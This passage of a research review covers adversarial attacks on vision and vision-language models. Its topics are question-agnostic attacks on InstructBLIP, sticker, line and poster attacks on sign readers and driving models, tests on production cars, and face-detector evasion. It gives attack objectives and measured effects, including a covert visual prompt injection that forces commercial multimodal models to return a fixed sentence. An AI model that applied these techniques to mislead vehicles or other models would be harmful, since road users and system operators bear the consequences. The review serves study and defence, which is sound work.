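They attacked BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, vision-language models with a component called the Q-Former between the image encoder and the language model. The Q-Former condenses the picture into a small set of features, which in InstructBLIP also depend on the question. QAVA takes a few random questions that have nothing to do with the picture. For each one, it compares the Q-Former's output for the original picture, $q$, with its output for the altered picture, $q'$, and maximises the average squared difference:

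$$\max_{x'}\; \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(q_{ij} - q'_{ij}\big)^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $M$ and $N$ are the dimensions of the output. The attack sums this loss over the random questions and follows its gradient. It doesn't need to run the language model, which cuts memory use by about 80%.

In the main test, InstructBLIP answered 50 questions about each of 32 pictures. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its answers agree with those of ten people. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

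| Where the attack aims | Questions it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 78.0 |
| Final answer | One of the test questions | 57.1 |
| Final answer | All 50 test questions | 42.4 |
| Final answer | 10 random questions | 57.6 |
| Q-Former | All 50 test questions | 44.4 |
| Q-Former | 10 random questions | 44.9 |
| Q-Former | 1 random question | 45.7 |

The attacker's choice of questions matters a great deal when the attack targets the final answer, but hardly at all when it targets the Q-Former. Zhang and colleagues say they can't yet explain why unrelated questions work so well. One likely reason is that the Q-Former uses much of the same visual information for every question, so an attack that distorts this information for one question distorts it for the rest.

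The result was similar on VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and asked questions about. QAVA lowered the score from 33.08 to 10.69 using ten random questions, while an attack given the actual question lowered it to 10.48. The two attacks also had different targets, since the one given the question aimed at the final answer. The Q-Former rows in the table are the fairer test, and they also show almost no advantage from having the actual questions.

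QAVA doesn't make every answer wrong. In the main test, InstructBLIP's score fell from 94.3 to 73.8 on yes-or-no questions, and from 67.0 to 22.1 on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers. Guessing explains part of this difference, because a guess is more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question. The attack is also untargeted, meaning it doesn't steer the model toward a particular wrong answer.

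Pictures altered to mislead one BLIP-2 or InstructBLIP model also worked well on the others, which share the same basic design. LLaVA has a different image encoder, and its score fell only from 78.3 to between 63.9 and 68.8, even when the attack used two techniques that improve transfer between models.

### Hard questions about unaltered pictures

A VQA model can also fail when the picture is unaltered. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes *AdVQA*, a collection of questions for which online workers questioned MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA competition, until it made a mistake. This took about five questions and four minutes on average. Other workers checked that the question was valid and the answer wrong, and ten more people supplied correct answers. Of the 75,669 questions asked, 28,522 passed this check.

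| Who answered | Ordinary questions (VQAv2) | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 91.2 |
| The model that the workers questioned | 73.6 | 10.3 |
| The same design, trained again | 71.4 | 26.6 |
| VILLA, trained on adversarial examples | 72.3 | 25.8 |
| M4C, which can read text in pictures | 67.7 | 33.5 |

The workers kept only questions that this model got wrong, so its score of 10.3 isn't very informative. The other models' scores are more useful, and most were no better than the 27.4 scored by always giving the most common answer for the type of question. But these scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, since the questions were chosen to be hard.

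Many questions required the models to count or read, for example to count the cartoon drawings on a cat's tie or name the brand of a television. These models could not do either reliably, and a more capable model might answer correctly without any special protection. VILLA's score suggests that training against small perturbations doesn't supply these abilities. Lack of ability can't explain the errors that image attacks caused on the Gold set and in the VQAttack study, because the models had answered those questions correctly before the attack.

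### Models of the mid-2020s

Most attacks on commercial vision-language models involve asking the model to describe the picture. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, instead try to make a model return one fixed sentence, whatever the user asks. They add faint text and a perturbation computed on surrogate encoders to the picture. The text alone had little influence unless the user asked about text in the picture. They report that the combination clearly outperformed earlier attacks on commercial models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The attack is partly prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input), so the results don't show how easily an attacker could get a plausible wrong answer to a particular question.

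Some newer open models have withstood a much smaller change. *Mind the Spike* (2026) altered pictures by a single brightness level out of 255 to create or remove massive activations, which are unusually large values inside a network. On seven of eight models from the Qwen and InternVL3.5 families, the attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts, but the models' scores on VQAv2 fell by only a few points. This is weak evidence that the models are robust, because the allowed change was an eighth of QAVA's and the attack was not designed to change the answers. The result does show that an attack can almost always create or remove these activations and still leave most answers correct.

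## Can altered signs and road surfaces mislead driving models?

Altered signs and road surfaces can mislead research models and driving models in simulators. Classifiers have given altered signs the wrong label an attacker chose in most frames filmed from a moving car, and black lines painted on a simulated road have made a driving model crash. But a wrong label, a wrong path and a collision are different results, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

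### Three kinds of driving system

A modular driving system works in stages. Perception finds and labels signs, lanes, vehicles and people. Prediction then estimates how the vehicles and people will move, and planning chooses a path. An attack on perception produces a wrong label, which the later stages may or may not act on. If the classifier misreads a stop sign in one frame but reads it correctly in the next nine, a planner that compares frames can ignore the error.

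An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. It outputs no label, so researchers measure an attack's effect on the steering angle, the car's path or its crashes. A vision-language driving model describes the scene and also recommends an action or plots a path, and either the description or the driving output can be wrong while the other is right.

### Stickers and printed signs

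Lu and colleagues tested printed stop signs in 2017 and argued that a perturbation works only at certain scales. An approaching car, they reasoned, would therefore misread the sign only over a short stretch of road.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, searched for one pattern that fooled a classifier of US road signs across many photographs of the same sign from different distances and angles. A mask confined the pattern to a few small areas, so they could apply it to a real stop sign as black and white stickers. The classifier identified the stop sign as a speed limit sign, the label the attackers had chosen, in every photograph in the lab test and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

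Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, showed that an attacker can make a sign-recognition system mistake an altered company logo for a traffic sign. Their test system looks for circles in each video frame, crops them out, and passes them to a classifier of 43 German traffic signs. It also picks up round logos, but the classifier usually gives these low confidence and a label that changes from frame to frame, so the system can discard them. A white-box attacker can alter a logo so that the classifier gives it one chosen label with high confidence. The classifier labelled one ordinary logo "bicycles crossing" with 59% confidence and the altered version "stop" with 100% confidence.

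The attack combines Carlini and Wagner's logit margin, here $F$, with Expectation over Transformation:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} F\big(\tau_i(x + M \cdot \delta)\big) + \max\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_p,\, L\big).$$

Each $\tau_i$ is a random change of perspective, brightness or resolution, and the mask $M$ keeps the perturbation on the sign. The last term penalizes the perturbation's size only above $L$, so that printing and filming don't erase the pattern.

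On 1,000 pictures of traffic signs, an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 96.38% of the time, but random transformations undid 89.75% of those successes, so the attack still worked on only about 10% of the signs. The new attack succeeded 99.07% of the time, and the transformations undid only 3.6% of its successes. Lu and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for perturbations designed for a single view but not for those designed for many.

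Sitawarin and colleagues also printed two examples of each kind of altered sign, fixed them to a pole, and drove towards them at about 10 miles per hour from 80 feet away. Altered traffic signs received the target label in 95.74% of the frames in which the system detected them, and signs designed from scratch in 95.24%. The rate for logos was 56.60%, so the abstract's claim of over 95% success in physical tests doesn't apply to them. The samples are small, since each drive took about five and a half seconds and supplied at most about 33 frames for classification.

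In these drive-by tests, the label stayed wrong for most of the approach, so altered signs can mislead sign classifiers even as the viewpoint changes, at least at low speed. Neither study connected the classifier to a planner, so the results don't show whether a car would have driven through the junction.

### Black lines on a simulated road

Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, wanted to measure the car's behaviour. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they painted black lines on the road that a human driver would probably take for tyre marks. Their main target was an end-to-end model trained to imitate human drivers. It receives the camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn right".

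A gradient attack on single pictures doesn't suit this problem, because the outcome depends on a simulated drive in which each steering error changes what the camera records next. The attackers therefore chose a position and angle for the lines on the road, ran a simulated drive, scored it, and tried again. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) calculated in their extended study, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, that trying every position and angle on a coarse grid would take about 375 drives for one line and 12,960 for two independent lines. Each drive takes 20 to 40 seconds.

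To reduce the number of drives, they used Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, which gives every untried pattern $\delta$ a predicted score $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. The next drive tests the pattern with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, $y_{\max}$:

$$u(\delta) = (\mu - y_{\max})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y_{\max}}{\sigma}.$$

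$\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal. Suppose the best score is 10. A pattern with a predicted score of 10.2 and an uncertainty of 0.2 has an expected improvement of 0.22. A second pattern with a predicted score of 9 and an uncertainty of 3 has an expected improvement of 0.76, so the search tries it first.

The score has to distinguish a near miss from a normal drive, so it can't just record whether the car crashed. The first study added up the steering angles, which fails when the car swerves and then recovers. If the lines change the angles from zero to −0.3, −0.3, +0.3 and +0.3, the sum is still zero. The extended study also tried adding up the absolute differences from a drive without lines, which gives 1.2 in this example.

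The absolute difference worked best. The table shows what happened in the 600 guided drives for each type of road. One drive can count in several columns, because a car that crashes has usually left its lane first.

| Road | No violation | Entered the opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight | 22.7% | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right turn | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

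These are shares of drives in a search that keeps returning to patterns that work, so they don't mean that a random pair of lines would cause a crash on 95% of right turns. The results also depend heavily on the score used to guide the search. When that score was the sum of steering angles, 99% of the straight drives had no violation, and the model looked almost immune. Undefended classifiers had looked much the same when Carlini and Wagner attacked them with a poor loss.

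The attacks made cars leave the lane more often on turns than on straight roads. Right turns also had noticeably more collisions than straight roads, but left turns had none.

Boloor and colleagues investigated the right turn by tracing the network's strongest internal responses back to the pixels that caused them. Without the painted lines, the network mainly followed the double yellow line in the middle of the road and steered right (+0.58). When the lines were added, it responded most strongly to them and steered left (−0.18). This resembled its behaviour on an ordinary left turn, where it responded most strongly to the kerb and steered at −0.24. Boloor and colleagues suggest that the network treated the lines as a kerb and steered away from them. This is plausible but rests on a comparison of single frames. On straight roads, the network could often recover after a swerve, which they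 attribute to training in which the car started from randomly shifted positions.

They also tried to make the car take a different route at a junction without breaking any rules, which was much harder. When the car's command was to turn right, lines made it go straight in 25.9% of attempts and turn left in only 1.4%. No attempt made it turn left when its command was to go straight.

Some patterns also made CARLA's other driving model, which had learned by trial and error, commit violations. But the attackers could run the target model through hundreds of drives, and all the roads and collisions were simulated.

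### Posters that change a driving model's advice

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested the vision-language driving models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD by putting adversarial patches on advertising panels in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scene, the car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing, and a patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car drives along a motorway with a concrete barrier on its right, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right.

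The attack is black-box. The search adds a random pattern $\epsilon_i$ to the patch, then subtracts it, and compares the losses $J$. With $N$ such patterns of strength $\sigma$, the estimated gradient at the patch $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i) - J(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_i)\big]\,\epsilon_i.$$

The loss uses text embeddings to measure how far the model's answer is in meaning from a target sentence. If adding a pattern to the patch gives a loss of 0.40 and subtracting it gives 0.46, the search moves the patch towards that pattern. One patch takes about 6,000 queries.

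An attack counts as successful in a frame if the model recommends the unsafe action. The table also shows how often the model's description mentioned the pedestrian or barrier with and without the patch.

| Model | Unsafe advice, crossing | Unsafe advice, motorway | Pedestrian mentioned | Barrier mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% → 21.2% | 88.5% → 47.9% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% → 34.8% | 91.2% → 58.3% |
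| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% → 48.2% | 87.4% → 52.1% |

Without an attack, the models gave unsafe advice in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. The errors also lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, spaced half a second apart, so a system that waits for a few consecutive frames to agree would not have filtered them out.

On the motorway, the models often mentioned the barrier and still advised turning towards it. OmniDrive mentioned the barrier in 58.3% of frames and gave the unsafe advice in 75.6%, so it must have done both in at least a third of frames. The exact share is uncertain because the study identified mentions by keyword, so "no barrier ahead" would count as one.

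Fernandez and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to their designs, but the evidence is weak. The combined success rates were 76.0%, 73.5% and 75.0%, differences within the reported margins of error. They also mention querying only Dolphins in their search for the patch, so the other two models may have been tested with a patch that wasn't made for them.

An earlier study by the same group made a separate patch for each model and tried it on all three. These are the success rates at the crossing from Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*:

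| Patch made for | On Dolphins | On OmniDrive | On LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The paper's headline transfer rate of 73% to 91% is a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. The success rates on other models were 58.3% to 72.1%. The 85% transfer rate given for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive appears to be wrong, because the patch worked about equally well on both models, which is 101% by the paper's definition. An attacker apparently doesn't need to know which of these models a car uses, although each figure comes from only five simulated drives.

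Both studies count recommendations. They don't report paths or collisions, so the unsafe advice is closer to a wrong label than to a crash.

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, attack driving video by altering the objects in selected frames, then the regions where objects move, so that the features of neighbouring frames no longer match. They computed the changes on surrogate models and report success on 71% of 800 videos for Video-LLaVA, 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% for Dolphins.

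An attack counts as successful if the model's descriptions before and after it have a word overlap below 0.5. Two descriptions can fall below that threshold and still mean the same thing. The paper's own example of equivalent instructions, "slow down" and "reduce speed", has no words in common. Bin Jahlan and colleagues also compare only one description of each original video with one of the altered video, which doesn't show how much two descriptions of the same video would differ without an attack. The figures therefore don't measure how often the model makes driving errors. The attacker would also have to change the camera's frames digitally, which a poster or sticker can't do.

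### Do the stated reasoning and the driven path fail together?

Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chip company NVIDIA, produces a path and a short written explanation, such as that it is slowing down to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack changes both. Their attack, which is also black-box, changes capital letters, scrambles words and adds spelling errors in the text that the model receives, but leaves the camera images unchanged. Faulty speech recognition could produce similar text.

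A language model judged whether the explanation's meaning had changed, based on the object it named, the object's relation to the car, the risk and the planned action. The path counted as a failure if it was worse than the driving model's path with clean text by more than a set amount.

In the open-loop test, the model predicted a path for each recorded scene but didn't control the car. The attacker had up to 100 tries on each of 195 scenes and needed only one to succeed. In the closed-loop test, the model drove through 50 simulated scenes, with one random corruption each time it received the text.

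| Model | Test | Explanation changed | Path worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | Open-loop | 76.5–88.9% | 33.6% |
| Alpamayo 1 | Closed-loop | 48–62% | 72% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Open-loop | 42.2–62.6% | 11.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Closed-loop | 40–44% | 48% |

The 89% for reasoning is an open-loop result, though the abstract presents both it and the 72% for the path as results from closed-loop simulation. The path failed more often in the closed-loop test even though the attacker couldn't search for the best corruption. This is probably because small errors add up once the car acts on them, though the two tests also define failure differently.

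The explanation and the path often failed separately. Large changes in one were only weakly associated with large changes in the other, although the parts of the explanation tended to change together. When an attack changed Alpamayo 1's explanation in the open-loop test, the share of predicted paths that would have hit something fell by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. When an attack worsened the path, that share rose by 5.8 points, to 15.6%. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the path is safe, and a strange explanation doesn't prove that the path is dangerous.

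The meaning of the corrupted text mattered little. Correctly spelled malicious instructions had little effect on Alpamayo 1, while misspelled harmless instructions caused about as many failures as misspelled malicious ones.

In the closed-loop simulation, successful attacks caused about three or four additional collisions for Alpamayo 1. Teymoorianfard and colleagues also examined the moments before each incident, but they had only four collisions to study for Alpamayo 1 and none for Alpamayo 1.5. The evidence that the corrupted text changes the path is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it causes crashes.

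## Do these attacks work on real cars?

Some of these attacks work on real cars. In 2019 and 2020, researchers reported attacks that made production cars misread speed limits, start to accelerate, or steer into the oncoming lane. But when another group tried published sign attacks on four commercial car models, 28 of the 30 combinations it tested had no effect. This may be partly because many cars store a sign once they have detected it, which tests on single pictures don't take into account. All these cars had driver assistance, which leaves a person responsible for watching the road, and none was a driverless taxi.

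### Early demonstrations

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, attacked the sign reader of a production car without access to its weights or scores. They worked for Harman, which supplies electronics to car makers. They used Sitawarin and colleagues' method to alter speed limit signs to fool their own classifier. They kept the perturbation to shades of grey so that it would look like wear or sun damage.

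The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the altered signs to fool the car, so they filtered them before printing any. They showed about 1,500 on a television and photographed the screen from various distances and angles. About 100 signs fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the original sign correctly. They hand-picked which of these to print.

The car then drove several laps of a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled its sign reader, and those signs did so on almost every lap. An attack counted as successful if the car reported the speed limit the attackers had chosen, or if the sign reader unexpectedly froze for about a minute. It counted as a failure if the car did not respond to the sign, although that would be a success for an attacker who wanted to hide the sign.

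The 40% figure applies only to signs that had passed a strict selection, so an altered sign picked at random would probably succeed much less often. Morgulis and colleagues recorded the sign reader's output, not whether the car changed speed. They don't name the car or its maker, or report any reply from the maker.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on the lane keeping of a Tesla Model S. The lab first tried to make the car overlook a lane line, but this took patches so conspicuous that the lab thought they would alert the driver. It concluded that lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken or partly hidden lines.

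The lab then tried to create a false lane line, since a network that readily recognises damaged lines might also detect one where there is none. It put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car took them for the continuation of its lane and steered into the lane for oncoming traffic. The lab doesn't report how often this worked. Morgulis and colleagues thought the false-lane attack had not yet been demonstrated in real driving conditions.

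In a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. Tesla was arguing there that an attentive driver would be safe, without disputing that the stickers misled the software. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to the South China Morning Post.

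The lab also turned on the car's automatic wipers by showing a pattern on a screen in front of the windscreen. Tesla objected that drivers would never face this situation and pointed out that the automatic setting was still a test version.

### A strip of tape on a speed limit sign

The security company McAfee tested two 2016 Tesla models that read signs with a Mobileye camera system. Its researchers began with four stickers designed to fool a classifier connected to a webcam. The stickers also fooled the cars, which read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers to see how many the attack needed, and found that a single short strip of black tape on the "3" was enough to cause the same error.

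On one of the cars, the driver could set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. The car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both models "sped up 50 miles per hour", which overstates what McAfee describes. McAfee told Fortune (2020) that the problem was not a serious risk to motorists.

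According to McAfee, Mobileye and Tesla were grateful for the research but had no plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such cases, and a 2020 car with the latest version did not misread the sign in McAfee's very limited test. Tesla's newest cars at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and didn't appear to read speed limit signs at all.

Mobileye also told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign could fool a person into reading 85. If so, it would not be an adversarial example, since people must still read the altered sign correctly for it to count as one. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the tape, but they may have read either number.

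The tape pattern also wasn't found by searching for the most damaging one. The result may show that this older camera was bad at telling a 3 from an 8, rather than that it was sensitive to carefully computed perturbations, though the effect on the driver is the same either way.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Each early study tested one or two car models, and two of the studies searched for an attack until they found one that worked. Their results show that an attack is possible, but not how well published attacks work on cars in general. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2024) tested attacks from the academic literature on four commercial car models, using 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and vehicle.

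Only two of the 30 combinations had any effect, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6%. Attacks that had to transfer from a surrogate could be expected to lose some effectiveness, but most of them failed completely.

Both successful combinations affected the same car's stop sign display function. They were two of the six combinations tested on that function, and each worked in all three of its runs. An attack that fails on most cars can therefore still work reliably on one, which is enough for an attacker who knows what the victim drives.

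The samples are small. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three trials. One more successful combination would have raised the overall rate from 6.67% to 10%. The rate also weights every combination equally, so it doesn't estimate how many cars on the road are vulnerable.

### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars used what they call spatial memorization. Once such a car has detected a sign, it keeps it in memory until it has driven past the sign's position. This helps in normal driving, because a lorry may briefly block the camera's view, and a sign leaves the picture shortly before the car reaches it.

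Storing the signs a car detects makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real sign. It has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign, because the car stores the sign after a single detection. An appearing attack makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, and it only has to succeed once for the car to store the false sign.

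Suppose there are $n$ such moments, and the attack succeeds at moment $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the moments are independent, the chances of success for the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

Over 20 moments, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each moment has only a $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ chance of hiding the sign every time. An appearing attack with a 10% success rate at each moment has a $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$ chance of making the car remember a false sign.

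| Success at each moment | Hiding attack, 20 moments | Appearing attack, 20 moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 0% | 18% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 88% |
| 50% | About one in a million | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 82% | Almost 100% |

To succeed on half of all approaches, a hiding attack needs a success rate of about 96.6% at each moment, while an appearing attack needs only 3.4%.

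The independence assumption is unrealistic because consecutive camera frames show nearly the same picture, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If outcomes were perfectly correlated, with an attack working either at every moment or at none, the hiding attack in the first example would succeed on 90% of approaches and the appearing attack on 10%. When successes tend to occur together, the true rates lie between those for independence and perfect correlation, at 12% to 90% for hiding and 10% to 88% for appearing.

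A success rate averaged over frames can therefore be misleading. A pattern that hides a stop sign in 19 frames out of 20 has a 95% success rate, but it fails against a car that stores the sign's detection from the remaining frame. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers failed to produce the chosen label in about 15% of the frames filmed from a moving car. If the classifier labeled the stop sign correctly in a few of those frames, a car with spatial memorization could still have detected and stored it.

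Requiring more evidence before a car remembers a sign would make the appearing attack harder but the hiding attack easier. Suppose a car stored a sign only after detecting it at three moments in a row. With the same 20 independent moments, the appearing attack's chance of success would fall from 88% to about 1.6%. But the hiding attack's chance would rise from 12% to about 98%, because the car would rarely detect the real sign three times in a row. A designer has to decide which mistake is worse, and the answer may differ between a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

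Spatial memorization can't explain all of the failures, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, so both successes were on a car that had it. Poor transfer from the surrogates probably explains some of the results, and differences in the cars' cameras and image processing may also contribute. Testing the same car with and without spatial memorization would separate these causes, but only its maker could easily do that.

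### Making a car see a sign that isn't there

If memory helps appearing attacks succeed, they should be the greater threat to commercial cars. A preprint by some of the same researchers supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) created pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that sign-recognition systems identify as stop signs or speed limits. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle without touching a real sign.

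The attack uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. The search adjusts the picture so that a surrogate sign detector reports the chosen sign. It uses only the part of the picture that contains the object, because otherwise some of the adversarial pattern ends up in the background. The loss also uses CLIP to keep out features that would let a person recognise the sign.

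This last part matters because an earlier attack of the same kind often left the word "STOP" visible. In a user study, 68% of participants recognised the attack's pictures as real traffic signs, so detecting a stop sign in one of them can hardly be called a mistake.

The new attack succeeded 83.3% of the time on average in physical tests at different distances and angles and in different light. On the sign readers of two production cars from different brands, with ten passes per scenario, it succeeded 97% of the time. That is far above the 6.67% in the earlier study, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because the attack was new and the 97% is a share of passes rather than of combinations. Ma and colleagues did not report a hiding attack on the same two cars, so their result is consistent with the prediction about memory but does not test it.

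The researchers measured the effect on driving in a simulator, where the attack always caused an unnecessary emergency stop and the earlier attacks never did. Whether a production car would stop depends on what it does with the signs it reads. McAfee tested speed limit signs because cars at the time didn't brake for stop signs on their own.

### Would other sensors catch the error?

Many cars have several kinds of sensor and combine their data, which is called sensor fusion. A camera records colour and brightness, while LiDAR measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from the camera doesn't change the person's shape, so the LiDAR should still detect an obstacle.

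Suppose the pattern makes the camera miss the pedestrian 90% of the time, and the LiDAR misses a pedestrian 2% of the time. If the errors are independent and the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it will miss the pedestrian 1.8% of the time. But it will also brake whenever either sensor raises a false alarm. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, false alarms become rarer, but the printed pattern can hide the pedestrian by fooling the camera alone.

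The independence assumption can fail here too. An attacker could try to build a solid object whose shape misleads the LiDAR and whose surface misleads the camera, or could fire laser pulses at the LiDAR to create false readings. Both are harder than putting up a poster. Fusion therefore makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on how the system combines the sensor readings and on whether one object can fool all the sensors.

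LiDAR's distance measurements don't help much with traffic signs, because a 35 and an 85 on the same metal plate have the same shape. A map with stored speed limits would be a better check. Mobileye told MIT Technology Review, in response to McAfee's findings, that autonomous vehicles would also rely on other data, such as crowdsourced maps. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 car brands they looked into combined the camera's sign readings with other data. Some of those brands may still do so, because makers don't always publish such details.

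A car with several sensors also may not use them all for every task. The Tesla that Tencent Keen Security Lab tested had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but the lab found that the car's lane keeping relied only on camera images. The lab suggested programming cars not to follow markings into a lane they have identified as being for oncoming traffic, which requires no additional sensor.

### Has anyone used such an attack on a public road?

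News coverage and regulators' records from 2025 and 2026 appear to contain no confirmed case of someone using an adversarial sign or road marking to mislead a car on a public road. McAfee believed in 2020 that an attacker could cause harm this way, but called the work "highly academic at this time". In a statement published by Tencent Keen Security Lab in 2019, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the lab's research. Tesla was responding to a different finding, which involved breaking into the car's computer.

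The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Drivers who see a wrong speed limit on the display will usually ignore it or blame a faulty camera, and an attacker could remove a strip of tape before anyone inspected the sign. An attacker who just wants to cause a crash has easier methods, such as removing the stop sign, which would also mislead human drivers.

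## Can a person evade or deceive face detection and face recognition?

People have done both in laboratory tests. Printed patches have hidden faces from a widely used detector, and patterned glasses and forehead patches have made recognition networks fail to recognize a person or mistake them for someone else. Avoiding recognition is usually easier than impersonating a chosen person. Most of the evidence comes from tests on publicly available networks with a few volunteers, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they would work on a system in use.

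### Detection, verification and identification

A face detector locates any faces in a picture. Verification compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as when a phone checks that the user is its owner. Identification searches a collection of known faces for the person in a new photograph. Detection comes first, so a face that the detector misses never reaches the other two steps.

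Verification usually computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two faces and accepts them as the same person if it exceeds a threshold. (Some systems use a distance instead. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two rules are equivalent.)

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The system has stored the embedding (1, 0) for Anna and (−0.6, 0.8) for Ben, and Anna stands in front of the camera:

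| What Anna wears | Embedding of her photograph | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Ben | Accepted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.00 | Anna |
| An evasion pattern | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.28 | −0.94 | Nobody |
| An impersonation pattern | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.60 | Ben |

Evasion, also called dodging, is an untargeted attack, and impersonation is a targeted one. A threshold of 0.7 would stop the impersonation in this example, but it would also make evasion easier and reject more genuine photographs.

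Identification can give a different result with the same embeddings. A system that has no threshold and stores only Anna's and Ben's faces would still name Anna in the second row, because 0.28 is higher than −0.94. If it stored thousands of people's faces, one of the others would probably score higher than 0.28, and the evasion would succeed. The success rate for evasion therefore depends on the number of stored faces and on whether the system can return "nobody".

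### Hiding a face from a detector

Faster R-CNN, a common detector design, first proposes regions that may contain an object, often thousands of them, and then scores each one. An attack has to make the detector score every region that covers the face as background, since a single region scored as a face is enough for a detection.

Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, trained a second network, the generator, to produce a perturbation for any photograph it receives. Training adjusts the generator to lower

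$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; Z_i^{\text{face}} - Z_i^{\text{background}}\big),$$

where $Z_i$ are the logits for region $i$ and $\lambda$ does the same job as Carlini and Wagner's constant $c$. The sum applies their logit margin to every region, and a region adds nothing once the detector takes it for background. (The formula in the paper has the two logits the other way round, which would penalise success, but its text describes the penalty given here.)

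They tested the attack on 600 photographs from 300-W, a collection of faces taken indoors and outdoors. The detector reports a face only when its confidence exceeds a threshold:

| Confidence threshold | Faces found, unaltered | Faces found, altered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 599 | 8 |
| 70% | 597 | 3 |
| 99% | 563 | 0 |

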